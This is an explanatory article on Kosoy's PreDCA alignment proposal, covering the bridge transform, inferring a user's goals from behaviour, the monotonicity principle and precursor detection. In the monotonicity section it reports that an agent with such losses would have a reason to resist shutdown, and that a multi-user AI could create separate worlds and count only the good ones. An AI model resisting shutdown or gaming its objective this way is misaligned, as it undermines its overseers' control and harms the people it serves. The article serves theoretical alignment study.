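This version loses one of the original's guarantees, as a counterexample in the article shows. Suppose there are two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one physical state. For an agent that knows nothing, the conservative transform gives α = {1, 2}, which amounts to confidence that computations and physics have no connection. If the agent then learns that universe 1 is the true one, the transform gives α = {1}, a possibility it had previously excluded. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair that also relied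 on the extreme contributions. They wrote that it easily avoids monotonicity but breaks the rules about refinement, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way. No one has yet proved a regret bound for physicalist agents with either version, so it is unknown how much the loss matters.

### What the other propositions guarantee

By Proposition 2.1, the transform exists for every hypothesis, and dropping α from its output returns exactly the original belief about programs and physics. The transform therefore adds information about which computations are running without distorting the belief it started from.

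According to Proposition 2.9, if one hypothesis is more specific than another, its transform is more specific too, so learning something never restores a possibility the agent had ruled out. Proposition 2.10 extends this to a change of vocabulary, such as the move from furniture to atoms. The added detail can reveal more computations but cannot remove known ones. Under Proposition 2.11, if the added detail depends on the programs only through what the coarse description already contained, the conclusions about which programs run stay the same, so padding the description with such detail cannot make extra programs appear to run.

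PreDCA uses a prior over hypotheses, and combining them can hide a computation. Suppose that under one hypothesis a light is on exactly when a program outputs 1, and under another it is on exactly when the program outputs 0. Under either hypothesis, the program surely runs. If an agent mixes the two equally, the light is on with probability one half whatever the output, and the program may now be unrealized. Mixing can destroy information in this way but cannot create it (Proposition 2.12). No information is lost if the hypotheses share no physical states, because each state then shows which hypothesis it came from (Proposition 2.13). An AI should therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then mix the results, which is how Kosoy and Appel define the transform of a prior.

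According to Proposition 2.8, on idempotence, α captures everything that physics determines about programs. Replacing the physical state with α and applying the transform again gives the same result, apart from the extra possibilities that always appear under Proposition 2.4. Even hypotheses that describe matter in incompatible terms yield sets α of the same kind, which the later steps of the protocol can use.

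A few results concern which programs to include. By Proposition 2.15, an agent can leave out programs whose outputs follow from those of other programs, and fill them in afterwards without changing the answer. Proposition 2.16, in the second appendix of proofs to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy 2021), compares three ways of handling a group of programs. Ignoring them gives the least information about the rest, treating them as part of the physical state gives more, and treating them as programs gives the most.

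### Why ordinary probability will not do

The calculator example relied on Knightian uncertainty about the program's output, and the transform gives the wrong answer without it. Consider a program that leaves no physical trace, and an agent that assigns probability one half to each output. The transform should allow that the program may well be unrealized. But if α = {0, 1} with full weight, the function s that turns every output into 0 produces a belief that the output is certainly 0. The hypothesis gives that output a probability of only one half, so the condition fails. A contribution can leave the program unrealized only if it is missing at least as much probability as it assigns to that possibility, so a contribution with no missing probability assigns all its probability to the program running.

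Certainty has the same effect. The universe always appears to be running the sum 2 + 2 to an agent that is sure the answer is 4, because the agent has no alternative output to compare. According to Kosoy, the transform more or less counts every program as always running when it is applied to Bayesian hypotheses. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the untraced program avoids this problem, since its hypothesis allows either output with full weight.

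This makes the answer depend on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, that fact counts as physically manifest in every world the hypothesis describes. So whether the universe runs a computation seems to be a matter of opinion, although physicalism was supposed to describe the world without reference to any observer.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a possible sense in which the verdicts are objective. An agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a fact, its memory is a physical trace of that fact. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist has to agree that if the first learns the fact, the fact becomes manifest. Kosoy and Appel list a formal treatment of this idea as future work. PreDCA needs one because the AI and its user should agree about which programs are running if the AI is to pursue the user's goals.

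### From finite sets to infinite ones

The proofs cover finite sets of programs, outputs and physical states. By Proposition 2.17, the transform is continuous on finite sets, meaning that a small change in the hypothesis changes the result only slightly. This is false on infinite sets. For example, a pointer on a continuous scale might stop at 0 if a program outputs 0 and at 1/n if it outputs 1. However large n is, the two positions are distinct and the program definitely runs. But in the limit the positions coincide, and the program may not be running. Kosoy and Appel wrote that a weaker property, Scott-continuity, still appears to hold, but they did not give a proof.

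They also reported considerable progress on infinite sets in 2021 and hoped to publish an article on it soon. The work that has appeared since consists mostly of definitions. In a January 2023 note on allowing infinitely many programs, Kosoy reports problems with letting the set Γ of computational universes be any compact Polish space (these spaces form a broad class of well-behaved infinite spaces). She proposed a more restrictive structure, the profinite field space, which consists of any number of variables that each take finitely many values. For example, the variables could be the outputs of infinitely many programs, each with a finite set of possible outputs. A map between two such spaces qualifies only if each variable in the result depends on finitely many of the original variables, and each original variable affects finitely many in the result. Her note defines the spaces and the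 maps but does not extend the propositions to them.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* extends the notation for beliefs from finite sets to compact Polish spaces, which is useful preparation but not a theorem about the transform. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) returns to finite sets and states that everything should generalise smoothly to infinitely many computations. It also argues that an infra-Bayesian agent can naturally restrict its attention to finitely many programs, which makes the restriction to finite sets less serious for any single question. But Kosoy and Appel expect to need an infinite time horizon to show that agents can reach arbitrarily high values of g, the measure of intelligence that the next step uses.

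Even finite sets are difficult to handle because of their size. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 computational universes, and so 2^1024 possible sets α. The theorems specify the correct answer but don't provide a way to compute it, and the article leaves open the computational complexity of the transform.

### Running a program or only settling its output

Soto objects that this step can count a program as realized when the universe does not run it. For example, one program might try to prove a formal system consistent by searching for a model of it, while another tries to prove it inconsistent by searching for a contradiction. If one succeeds, the other cannot, so an AI with a correct grasp of mathematics has only hypotheses in which the two programs give opposite results. Suppose the universe contains a computer that runs the search for a model, and nothing that runs the search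 for a contradiction. Changing the output of the missing program would still change the output of the one on the computer, and therefore the physical world, so the transform counts both as realized.

Soto notes that Kosoy herself said in an earlier conversation that the test detects which outputs the universe has information about. He thinks an alignment scheme has to identify which programs are actually running.

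Kosoy defended how the transform treats programs that do the same thing. If one program is an uploaded human and she knows that another is functionally equivalent to it, she counts the other as an uploaded human too. Soto replied with a harder case. One program searches for a model of a theory. Another simulates a room with a human and a computer that gives the human an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the same theory, and it outputs whether the human screamed. Both programs stop at a fixed time, and one of the two searches is known to finish by then, so each program's output is the opposite of the other's. Soto asked whether the transform implies that someone is being tortured if the universe runs only the search for a model.

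Kosoy replied that it does not, because a simulated human involves many more computations than the final scream. Everything the human does along the way is also the output of some program. The physical state determines those outputs if the room is really being simulated, but not if only the search is running. The transform cannot rearrange a program to produce information that was never there. Soto accepted this answer.

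His concession covers the case that matters most to PreDCA, because PreDCA looks for agents. An agent's program has a response to every history of observations, and a single bit elsewhere in the universe cannot settle many of those responses. But the original point about the two searches still stands, since the transform does count a program that nobody runs. It would also count a person as running wherever something predicted all of that person's responses exactly, by whatever method. Rough prediction is not enough. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a man who dislikes both rain and being kissed by men. He can work out that he would dislike such a kiss in a thunderstorm, but his exact response remains open unless something computes it in full. Anyone who thinks that a person exists only where the right physical process takes place will think the transform counts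 too many programs as running. Kosoy rejects that view, and the theorems don't settle the disagreement because they take her criterion as the definition.

### One copy or many

The transform determines whether the universe runs a program on a given input, but not how many times. Kosoy considers this correct because she thinks the number of copies is not well defined. She asked Filan to imagine two servers in different rooms running the same AI, which look like two copies. Moving the servers into one room should make no difference. She also asked about a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, and one that merely has thicker wires. She sees no point at which one copy clearly becomes two. The theory still distinguishes an agent that sees a red room from one that sees a green room, because the inputs differ.

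This does not harm the search for the user, which only requires knowing whether a program runs. Soto worries about the later step of inferring the user's values. Even if Kosoy is right and humanity would eventually agree with her, users will probably still have moral intuitions that depend on numbers, such as the belief that two identical lives full of pain are worse than one. The theory has no quantity that corresponds to this belief. Soto suspects that the AI could therefore infer the user's goals incorrectly, and he takes the conflict as a sign that people do not yet understand the role of computations well enough to build one view of it into an AI.

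### How firmly the step stands

The mathematical results about the bridge transform are proved for finite sets, but its account of what it means for the universe to run a program is a definition, not a proved result. Kosoy and Appel say that most of the justification for this definition comes from its pleasing mathematical properties, and that the idea of freely changing outputs was not what originally led them to it.

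There are now two bridge transforms, each with a property the other lacks. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes looking for a list of requirements that only one transform can satisfy, which would give a reason beyond convenience to prefer that transform. Nobody has found such a list. Because of the counterexample to refinement, the list could not include everything Kosoy and Appel originally wanted and still allow the transform to rule out programs.

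Quantum mechanics has provided one demanding test. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* assumes that each measurable quantity follows the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement results, and leaves the correlations between quantities open. It then uses the bridge transform to determine which copies of an observer, each having seen a different result, the universe contains. Kosoy had told Filan that she expected ordinary experiments to have single outcomes in a single universe. The article now acknowledges that two of its claims are false and that one can therefore regard the theory as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. Kosoy still thinks the theory passes the test, at least to a first approximation. But the correction shows that even people who know the definition well can struggle to tell what it implies about a particular world,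 and PreDCA would have to apply it to worlds that contain human beings.

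## Inferring the user's utility function

The bridge transform gives PreDCA a set of running programs under each hypothesis. The AI must work out which of those programs are agents and what each agent wants. To do this, it compares each program's policy with others the program might have followed. If very few of the alternatives would have served some goal equally well, the program is good at pursuing that goal, and the AI has some reason to attribute the goal to it.

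### Goals defined over computations

Each hypothesis describes the physical world in its own terms, so a goal defined in terms of diamonds has no meaning under a hypothesis defined only in terms of quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel therefore define loss functions on the pair (y, α) that the bridge transform produces, where y gives the output of every program and α is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical state.

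A selfish agent's loss then depends on which inputs its own source code receives. For an agent that wants diamonds, a designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined, and the loss depends on whether the universe runs the programs that compute how diamonds behave under that theory. An ordinary diamond counts because its behaviour determines those programs' output. Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are fairly similar. Most of what people value involves other people, so a human loss function might depend on a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. Nobody has written down such a theory, and Kosoy and Appel were not sure how to extend the construction to theories that involve chance.

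This choice of domain helps with alignment. A user and an AI take different actions and receive different observations, so loss functions defined on actions and observations would be hard to compare. All physicalist loss functions have the same domain, so it is trivial to define what it means for two agents to have the same goals, as noted in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

### The measure g

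Let G be a program and G* the policy it implements. Definition 1.6 in Kosoy and Appel's article sets its physicalist intelligence at

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[ Lpol(π) ≤ Lpol(G*) ], with π drawn at random from ξ.

Here L is a loss function, ζ is a prior over physicalist hypotheses, and ξ is a distribution over baseline policies. Lpol(π) is the expected loss if the program had followed π. With base-2 logarithms, a program has g = 10 if one baseline policy in 1,024 does at least as well, and each halving of that share adds one to g.

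Lpol(π) is the worst-case expected loss after applying the bridge transform to each hypothesis in the prior and keeping only the possibilities in which the program behaves as π prescribes. If the program had to match π on every conceivable history, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself that someone had started up with fake memories. It could then not trust its own memory, and so could not learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require a match only on histories the agent really experienced, meaning that the universe ran its code at every earlier stage. They call this definition tentative because just one result supports it so far, which shows that the definition depends only on what π does on possible inputs.

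The theory has no perfect agent to use as a reference point, since g cannot be infinite. Kosoy and Appel expect that g can be arbitrarily large. Their idea is a program that obtains its own source code, searches every policy by brute force, and picks one whose loss is within a tiny margin of the best. In 2021 they listed proving that g is unbounded as future research.

### Weighing candidate goals

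The definition of g takes the loss function as given, whereas PreDCA has to discover it. Kosoy's 2022 version of the protocol does so by giving every candidate utility function U a weight:

weight(U) = 2^−K(U) / Pr[ π does at least as well as G* on U ].

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. A candidate utility function gains weight if few baseline policies score as well on it as the program does, and loses weight if its shortest description is long. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

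The weight equals 2^(g − K(U)), and Kosoy uses the exponent to measure how much of an agent the program is. So the utility function that best explains the program is also the one that makes it look most like an agent. The complexity term, K(U), keeps ordinary objects from scoring highly. A table has a very high g for a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but this function has to describe the whole table, and the length of the description cancels the high g.

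These are all definitions. No theorem shows that the candidate with the greatest weight is what a person values, or even close to it.

### The goal of behaving exactly as one does

Any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, whatever the agent believes about the world. Armstrong and Mindermann used examples like this to argue that no one can infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour alone. Kosoy thinks penalising complexity solves the problem.

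A reader of Leake's summary asked what would happen if the baseline policies were uniformly random. Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes everything the user does over 5,000 choices between two actions. A utility function that rewards only that exact behaviour also takes about 1,000 bits. A random sequence of choices matches the behaviour with probability 2^−5000, so the function's weight is 2^−1000 / 2^−5000 = 2^4000. A 20-bit utility function would get a higher weight only if fewer than 2^980 of the 2^5000 possible sequences scored at least as well on it as the user's own. For almost any goal a person might have, more sequences than that would do as well, so the AI would conclude that the user's only goal is to do exactly what the user does.

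Another reader replied that the remedy is to make ξ a simplicity prior, which gives a policy that takes k bits to describe a probability of roughly 2^−k. Kosoy and Appel had already recommended this. The baseline then produces the user's exact policy with probability of about 2^−1000, so the copying utility function gets a weight of 2^−1000 / 2^−1000, or about 1. If 2^−30 of baseline policies do as well as the user on the 20-bit function, its weight is 2^−20 / 2^−30 = 2^10, and the AI prefers it to the copying function by a factor of about a thousand.

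A simplicity prior also limits g. A program's own policy always counts among the policies that do at least as well as it does, so the share of such policies can't fall much below 2^−k, and g can't rise much above k. As a result, g underrates agents that are powerful but simple. One commenter described a short program that approximates AIXI, with its precision set by an extremely fast-growing function. The program would be a formidable optimiser, but its short description would keep its g low. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and that a realistic measure would have to account for computing time as well as length. The problem is more serious for screening candidate users than for inferring a person's goals, since nobody expects a human mind to have a very short description.

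### A conjecture that failed

In her 2023 status article, Kosoy studied a closely related measure for Cartesian agents, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It replaces the share of policies that do as well as the agent with the length of the shortest one that does. If the agent's prior is known, the measure is

g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

where the minimum is over policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility on U as π does. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether the versions based on length and on share agree up to a constant.

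She used g₀ to ask whether behaviour determines a goal even in the easiest case, when g₀ is infinite and the agent does exactly what AIXI would do for some computable utility function. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, then the functions are locally equivalent. That is, for any infinite history, there are constants a > 0 and b such that U₁ = aU₂ + b on all histories that share a long enough beginning with it. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which gamble an agent prefers, so after a long enough beginning, U₁ and U₂ would rank everything that could still happen in the same way.

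A commenter asked whether one could alter U slightly, far from anything the optimal policy does, without making the policy suboptimal. In Go, for example, changing the value of a bizarre position from −1 to −1.01 should not affect the winning strategy. Kosoy conceded at once that the conjecture was false as stated and gave a counterexample. In it, U₂ is the same as U₁, except that it is 0 whatever happens after a particular action that the optimal policy never takes. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this change cannot make the action more attractive, and the same policy remains optimal. But U₂ is constant after that action, while U₁ may vary. If U₁ does vary there, no rescaling with a > 0 can turn one into the other.

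Kosoy suggested possible repairs, and a note she added to the article says that other versions of the conjecture might be true, but she has not added a proof of one. Any repair has to weaken the conclusion or strengthen the assumption. One could compare U₁ and U₂ only on histories that the optimal policy can produce. That weaker claim would not determine how the user values outcomes that a powerful AI could bring about but that were never open to the user, and those are the values PreDCA most needs to infer. One could instead require the policy to be the only optimal one, even after actions it would never take. That would exclude the counterexample, because under U₂ every way of continuing after the rejected action is equally good, but it is a demanding assumption to make about a human.

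### Imperfect agents

Even a repaired conjecture would apply only to perfect agents, and Kosoy points out that an AI could not improve on what they do. The AI can presumably infer a utility function more or less exactly only as the agent's score grows without limit, and an agent at that limit is already optimal. For any finite score, the AI could do better than the user, but it might infer the goal slightly wrongly, and that error could cancel the benefit of pursuing the goal more effectively.

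Suppose a user wants to be healthy but smokes. One candidate goal, "health", takes 20 bits to describe, and 2^−28 of baseline policies serve it as well as the user does, so its weight is 2^8. Another, "health and cigarettes", takes 25 bits, but only 2^−34 of policies serve it as well as the user does, so its weight is 2^9. The AI concludes that the user probably values smoking. It may be right, but it would make the same calculation for someone who hates smoking and cannot stop. Any consistent weakness looks like a goal to the AI if including it improves the fit by more bits than it adds to the description.

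Kosoy does not think human irrationality defeats the approach. She argues that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and behave differently once they learn about it. This matters for PreDCA because a policy includes how the user would respond to new information, so a mistake they would correct looks different from a preference they would keep. The argument helps less with the smoker, who already knows the facts.

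Kosoy also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned makes sense only if people's values are more or less well defined. A physicist can talk about the sun's centre of mass although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, and she thinks human values are a useful approximation of the same sort. If a person consists of several agents, or has preferences that change over time, the theory may need extending, or the parts may cooperate closely enough to act as one agent. This argument supports the assumption that the user has a utility function, but it does not show that the weights would identify it correctly.

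The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language alters each K(U) by a bounded amount, but the bound can be large. If one candidate has a weight of 2^10 and another 2^4, switching to a language that describes the second in 7 fewer bits and the first in the same number reverses the ranking. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be stable for strongly agentic policies and accepts that it won't be for a rock. Nobody has calculated how stable it would be for a human.

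The user's beliefs cause a further ambiguity. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet. Kosoy notes that one can sometimes change an agent's utility function and prior together without changing the decision problem. She suggests that an AI that has to infer both should recover only their product. But to act on the user's goals with its own, better information, the AI has to separate what the user wants from what the user expects.

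### Present values and wiser ones

Even if the inference works perfectly, the AI gets the goals that the user held just before the AI existed, which may not be the goals the user would hold after more thought. The commenter who doubted that PreDCA extrapolates what people want thought the weights would favour the cruder goals. For example, one utility function might measure happiness by certain chemical states in the brain, and another might measure it as a wiser person would understand it, so that a brain in a vat full of pleasant chemicals doesn't count as happy. An average person's behaviour promotes both about equally well, but the second function is probably longer to describe, so it gets less weight. If it is 30 bits longer, the first is about a billion times more probable.

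The user's behaviour probably doesn't serve both goals equally well. A policy covers every situation the user might face, including an offer of the vat, which many people would refuse. Refusing counts against the chemical goal, and fewer baseline policies would match the user on the wiser goal than on the chemical one. But the AI compares expected utilities under a prior in which few people ever receive such an offer, so the difference may be small. Nobody can yet estimate the quantities that determine whether it outweighs 30 bits.

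Soto raises a related concern in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022). He grants that if the protocol works, the user's utility function will favour leaving many decisions to future humanity, so the AI would not simply make today's preferences permanent. He still expects the user's values to shape the future permanently in subtler ways. For example, a user who wants people to become wiser has a particular idea of what wisdom is, and the AI would act on that idea.

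### Why no computation can count as bad

The objections so far would apply to most methods that infer goals from behaviour, but the monotonicity principle is specific to physicalism. Under this principle, an agent's loss never rises when the universe runs more computations.

The principle follows from downward closure, the property that the bridge transform never rules out that more programs are running. Proposition 3.1 in Kosoy and Appel's article gives the consequence for loss functions. For any loss function f, let

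fmax(y, α) = the largest value of f(y, α′) over all sets α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

A smaller set α means that physics settles more computational facts, so fmax gives each situation the worst loss that could result if more programs turned out to be running. The proposition is that f and fmax have the same expected loss under every downward-closed belief. This holds because the agent plans for the worst case its belief allows, and wherever that belief allows a program to be idle, it also allows the program to be running, so the expected loss under f already reflects any greater loss from running it.

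For example, let f be 1 if a certain program, a mind in agony, is running and 0 if it isn't. Then fmax is 1 in both situations, so evidence that the program need not be running doesn't lower the expected loss. If f is instead 1 when the program is idle and 0 when it runs, fmax is identical to f, and the agent can sensibly try to get the program to run. This kind of agent can therefore want computations to run but can't want to avoid them. Kosoy and Appel concluded that one might as well require every loss function to be monotone from the start.

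When a reader asked for an explanation without symbols, Kosoy described a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe may contain neither experience, one of them or both. Monotonicity imposes four inequalities on the loss:

- L(neither) ≥ L(red only)
- L(neither) ≥ L(green only)
- L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(green only) ≥ L(both)

The agent can prefer either room. An agent that hates the green room might assign a loss of 0.1 to red alone and 0.9 to green alone. But then its loss for having both experiences can be at most 0.1, and its loss for having neither must be at least 0.9. Adding a green experience to a red one can never increase the agent's loss, however much it hates the green room.

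If a selfish agent dies, the universe stops running its code on new inputs. These inequalities therefore imply that death is the worst possible outcome and that an extra copy of the agent can never be harmful. Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents uses the loss of the best-off copy, so if one copy has a loss of 0.2 and another has 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.2. They remark that such an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and creating another, disconnected world is never a mistake, whatever happens to its inhabitants.

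Many people disagree. They can imagine lives worse than death and worlds that would be better off not existing. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical claim. When the same reader asked how the framework could model humans as agents at all, her short answer was that she didn't know. The conflict with human preferences is especially damaging to PreDCA because the AI has to find the user's goals among the functions the theory allows. If those functions all rank torment above nonexistence, they exclude the goals of any user who disagrees.

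### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility. They favoured the view that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. There was no evolutionary pressure to make them so, and people took centuries to stop treating their own minds as metaphysically special. A theory of humans might then have to describe them as Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with added rules for predicting which of several copies a person will experience being. This would explain the conflict, but the AI would need another definition of g for its user. In 2023, Kosoy still listed as an open question whether the protocol should model the user as a Cartesian agent or a physicalist one.

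Alternatively, the formalism could simply be wrong, although the easy repair they knew breaks the rules about refinement.

They also considered reinterpreting the preference for death. An agent has never died before, so if it is open-minded it can never be sure what follows death and gives some probability to an afterlife. Death then ranks above the worst conceivable outcome, and a person who prefers death to torture may find it hard to believe that death is the end. But this explains the preference as a belief instead of a value, and PreDCA treats the two differently. An AI that adopted the user's utility function and then became confident that death is final would keep the user alive under torture and regard that as what the user wanted.

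The last response was to accept the consequences and agree that more computation is always better. A commenter offered an evolutionary argument in favor of this, but admitted it was speculative. Our ancestors had to put avoiding certain dangers above almost everything else, so they evolved an overwhelming aversion to some kinds of suffering, and the occasional wish not to exist is a side effect. Even if this is true, it doesn't help an AI that must serve the user's goals, because a preference that began as a side effect is still the user's preference.

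### How much harm it might do

Kosoy and Appel also asked what would happen if an AI learned a user's loss function and acted on its monotone version. Their toy model has a user who cares about the history of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. The AI's loss is the loss of the best portion of history that the universe actually computes, assuming the worst about the rest. They argued that the outcome would be close to the best for the user in all probable scenarios.

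They found two kinds of exception. The AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and a worse future, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, and count only the good ones, though they saw little incentive for that in most cases.

A footnote in their article describes a case where the incentive exists. An AI that serves several users could create a separate world for each of them and count this as a success, even if Alice's world contained atrocities that horrify Bob. The first version of PreDCA had this incentive because it served all its human precursors together. Narrowing the protocol to a single user removes it. Kosoy and Appel also thought the problem might be milder for AIs that imitate people without learning their loss functions, but this doesn't help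 PreDCA, which infers the user's utility function.

Their argument is informal, and they warned that they could easily have overlooked some failures. It covers an AI that starts with the user's true loss function and distorts it only by making it monotone. PreDCA would apply the restriction earlier, while still inferring what the user wants. If a user fears torture more than death, the monotone function that best fits their behaviour might also differ from their real goals in other ways.

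### The attempt to remove the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from April 2025, attributes the problem to the formalism and introduces the conservative bridge transform. In the example of the mind in agony, an agent that sees no trace of the program now believes the program is not running and expects a loss of 0. It expects a loss of 1 if the program must be running, so it can prefer the world without the program.

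The article proves that the new transform can produce every belief about programs that meets two conditions: the belief must treat the true computational universe as possible, and the agent can't be sure of a computation's result unless the universe runs that computation. Applying the transform to such a belief leaves it unchanged. A selfish agent with several copies also no longer has to judge its life by the copy that fares best. Kosoy's status article now calls the result a seemingly satisfactory solution to monotonicity.

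An agent that can prefer that some computations not run may avoid simulating a suffering person in detail and rely on rough predictions instead, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* counts as an advantage. But it may also fail to run programs it needs to learn from, to avoid running the wrong one. The article suggests making the agent indifferent to what happens on one trusted computer. Nobody has worked out a learning theory that would show whether this is enough. The article also keeps the 2021 definition of an agent, so goal inference still has to be redone with the new transform.

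### What a theorem would have to show

Proposition 3.1 and the basic properties of the 2025 transform are proved. The measure g, the weights and the agency score are defined. The claim that g is unbounded is a conjecture, supported by a sketched construction. The claim that matters most to the user is that the AI would end up with something close to the user's goals. That claim is informal, and the nearest precise statement, about perfect Cartesian agents, was false.

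A useful theorem would have to cover agents with finite g. It can't be expected to guarantee exact recovery of such an agent's utility function, and the protocol may not need that. It would be enough to bound the user's loss when the AI acts on the inferred function, and to show that the bound is smaller than the user's gain from having a more capable agent. The bound would have to hold for outcomes far outside the user's experience, where the smoker's habits and the failed conjecture both suggest that behaviour is a weak guide to the utility function. The theorem would also assume that the AI had found the right program to study.

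## Detecting precursors and picking out the user

Even counting only people, a hypothesis about the real world contains billions of agents, and PreDCA has to choose one of them to serve. It first looks for the agents that could have stopped the AI from existing, then for the one among them in closest contact with the AI.

### Everyone who could have prevented the AI

Let G be the AI and H another agent that exists according to a hypothesis Θ. Under Kosoy's definition, H is a precursor of G if there is some policy σ such that G's source code would not run if H followed σ. This holds even if H was very unlikely to follow σ.

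A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from running, whether or not it intended to create the AI. If an operator starts the AI by pressing a button, he is a precursor because he could have left the button alone. So is a colleague next door who could have pulled out the plug. The office cat could have gnawed through the power cable, so it counts as much as an engineer who spent ten years designing the AI. All the operator's ancestors qualify too, as do any aliens who could have invaded Earth a thousand years ago.

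The definition excludes any agent that exists only because of the AI's choices. The AI has Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, so the bridge transform does not show that such an agent's program runs. An assistant program that the AI writes, for example, is not a candidate for the user. Kosoy deferred the case of agents that exist only with a certain probability.

### When the hypothesis already settles what happened

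The definition fails if Θ already implies that H creates the AI, or that H does not interfere. This puzzled a reader, who thought that if H creates the AI, the AI surely would not run if H had decided against it. Kosoy replied that the usual infra-Bayesian counterfactual does not work in this case.

To see why, treat the operator's decision as a single bit, with 1 for pressing the button, and suppose the AI runs exactly if he presses it. The counterfactual "he does not press" keeps only the contributions in Θ that put no weight on 1. The result depends on what Θ says about the decision:

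- If Θ has Knightian uncertainty about it, one remaining contribution has its full weight on "not pressed, AI off". The AI does not run, and the operator is a precursor.
- If Θ gives pressing a probability of 0.9, the remaining contributions have a total weight of at most 0.1. All of it is on "AI off", and one can rescale it to 1.
- If Θ implies that he presses, only the contribution that is zero everywhere remains.

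The last result has no member that sums to one, so it is not an ultradistribution in Kosoy and Appel's sense, and rescaling cannot fix this. It gives every loss function an expected loss of zero and contains no information about whether the AI runs. The test therefore fails to identify the operator as a precursor, although he is the most obvious one in the scene.

Kosoy considers it safe to assume the necessary Knightian uncertainty about an agent's own future actions, but not in general. This is awkward for PreDCA because a detailed hypothesis about how the AI came to exist may leave no such uncertainty about what its makers did.

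Kosoy raised three considerations about how much this matters. One is that a hypothesis implying what H does may need a description so long that a simplicity prior gives it negligible weight. The description would have to be much more than ten bits longer, since ten extra bits reduce the weight only by a factor of about a thousand. Nobody has estimated how much longer it would be.

Suppose Θ leaves H's decision open, whatever the AI's policy. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, which may be that H never creates the AI. No policy can then give the AI an expected utility above the value of a world without it. Kosoy thinks this is liable to make the hypothesis "effectively falsified", so that it no longer influences the AI's choices. The problem is then worse, because the AI may ignore the hypotheses in which the precursor test works most simply.

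But H's decision may also depend on how the AI would behave, as in Newcomb's problem. An engineer who has studied the design might start the AI only if she expects it to behave well. The hypothesis then leaves her decision open but links it to the AI's policy. Her decision keeps its influence, so the test detects her. Kosoy finds this plausible. The argument suits a careful engineer but is less convincing for an operator who starts the AI with no idea what it will do.

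### Soft counterfactuals

Kosoy's proposed repair is to apply the counterfactual to less specific versions of the hypothesis as well. A coarsening of Θ is a hypothesis that Θ implies but that leaves more open. Even if Θ settles what the operator does, one of its coarsenings may not. She calls the original method a hard counterfactual and the new one a soft counterfactual, and suggests the following procedure:

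1. Take the whole portion of the simplicity prior that consists of coarsenings of Θ.
2. Apply the counterfactual to this mixture.
3. Rescale the result so that it is an ultradistribution again.

In the example, suppose the mixture contains three hypotheses. Θ, in which the operator presses the button and the AI runs, has weight 0.75. A coarsening in which the AI runs if and only if he presses has weight 0.2, and one in which the AI runs whatever he does has weight 0.05. In the counterfactual where he does not press, Θ contributes nothing, the first coarsening puts 0.2 on "AI off", and the second puts 0.05 on "AI on". After rescaling, the AI is off with probability 0.8, so the operator now looks like a precursor.

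The repaired definition needs a cut-off, because the original requires that the AI not run, and in this example it still runs with probability 0.2. If the two coarsenings swapped weights, the AI would run with probability 0.8 and the operator would hardly look like a precursor. The result therefore depends on which coarsening is simpler to state. In a realistic hypothesis, the laws of physics that connect the button to the computer also explain much else, so a coarsening that removed only that connection would probably need a longer description. But nobody has proved that soft counterfactuals generally identify the agents that really influenced the AI's existence.

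The precursor test and its repair are therefore both definitions with no theorems about them. The original definition is precise but fails in an important case. The repair avoids that failure, but its results depend on a prior that Kosoy and Appel have not specified.

### The nearest agent

Kosoy proposed measuring how closely each agent interacts with the AI, so that the AI would serve the user "rather than e.g. any human that ever lived (and maybe some hominids)".

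The measurement uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The test for whether agent A affects agent B uses a counterfactual in which A acts at random at some point on its timeline. It measures the mutual information between those actions and B's observations during some later interval. Because A's actions are random, any mutual information must come from A's influence on B, not from a common cause.

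Suppose the AI prints one of eight symbols at random. The operator reads the screen, so his observations contain three bits about the AI's action. A colleague next door hears a beep for four of the eight symbols and gets one bit. A sleeping cat gets none. The same method works in the other direction, with the operator acting at random and the AI observing.

Kosoy combines the two directions using causal cones, which resemble the light cones of relativity. The future cone from the AI's origin contains everything the AI can affect. The past cone from a later time t on the AI's timeline contains everything that can affect the AI by then. An agent in both cones has received something from the AI and had time to respond. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor who is in both cones for the smallest t. The operator might read a line and type a reply within three seconds, while the colleague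 hears a noise and knocks on the door after a minute. Aliens 50 light-years away would need at least a century to respond.

The precursor test is still needed because, as Kosoy notes, the AI could otherwise create a new agent and make that the nominal user. A program on the AI's own hardware could reply in microseconds, faster than any human.

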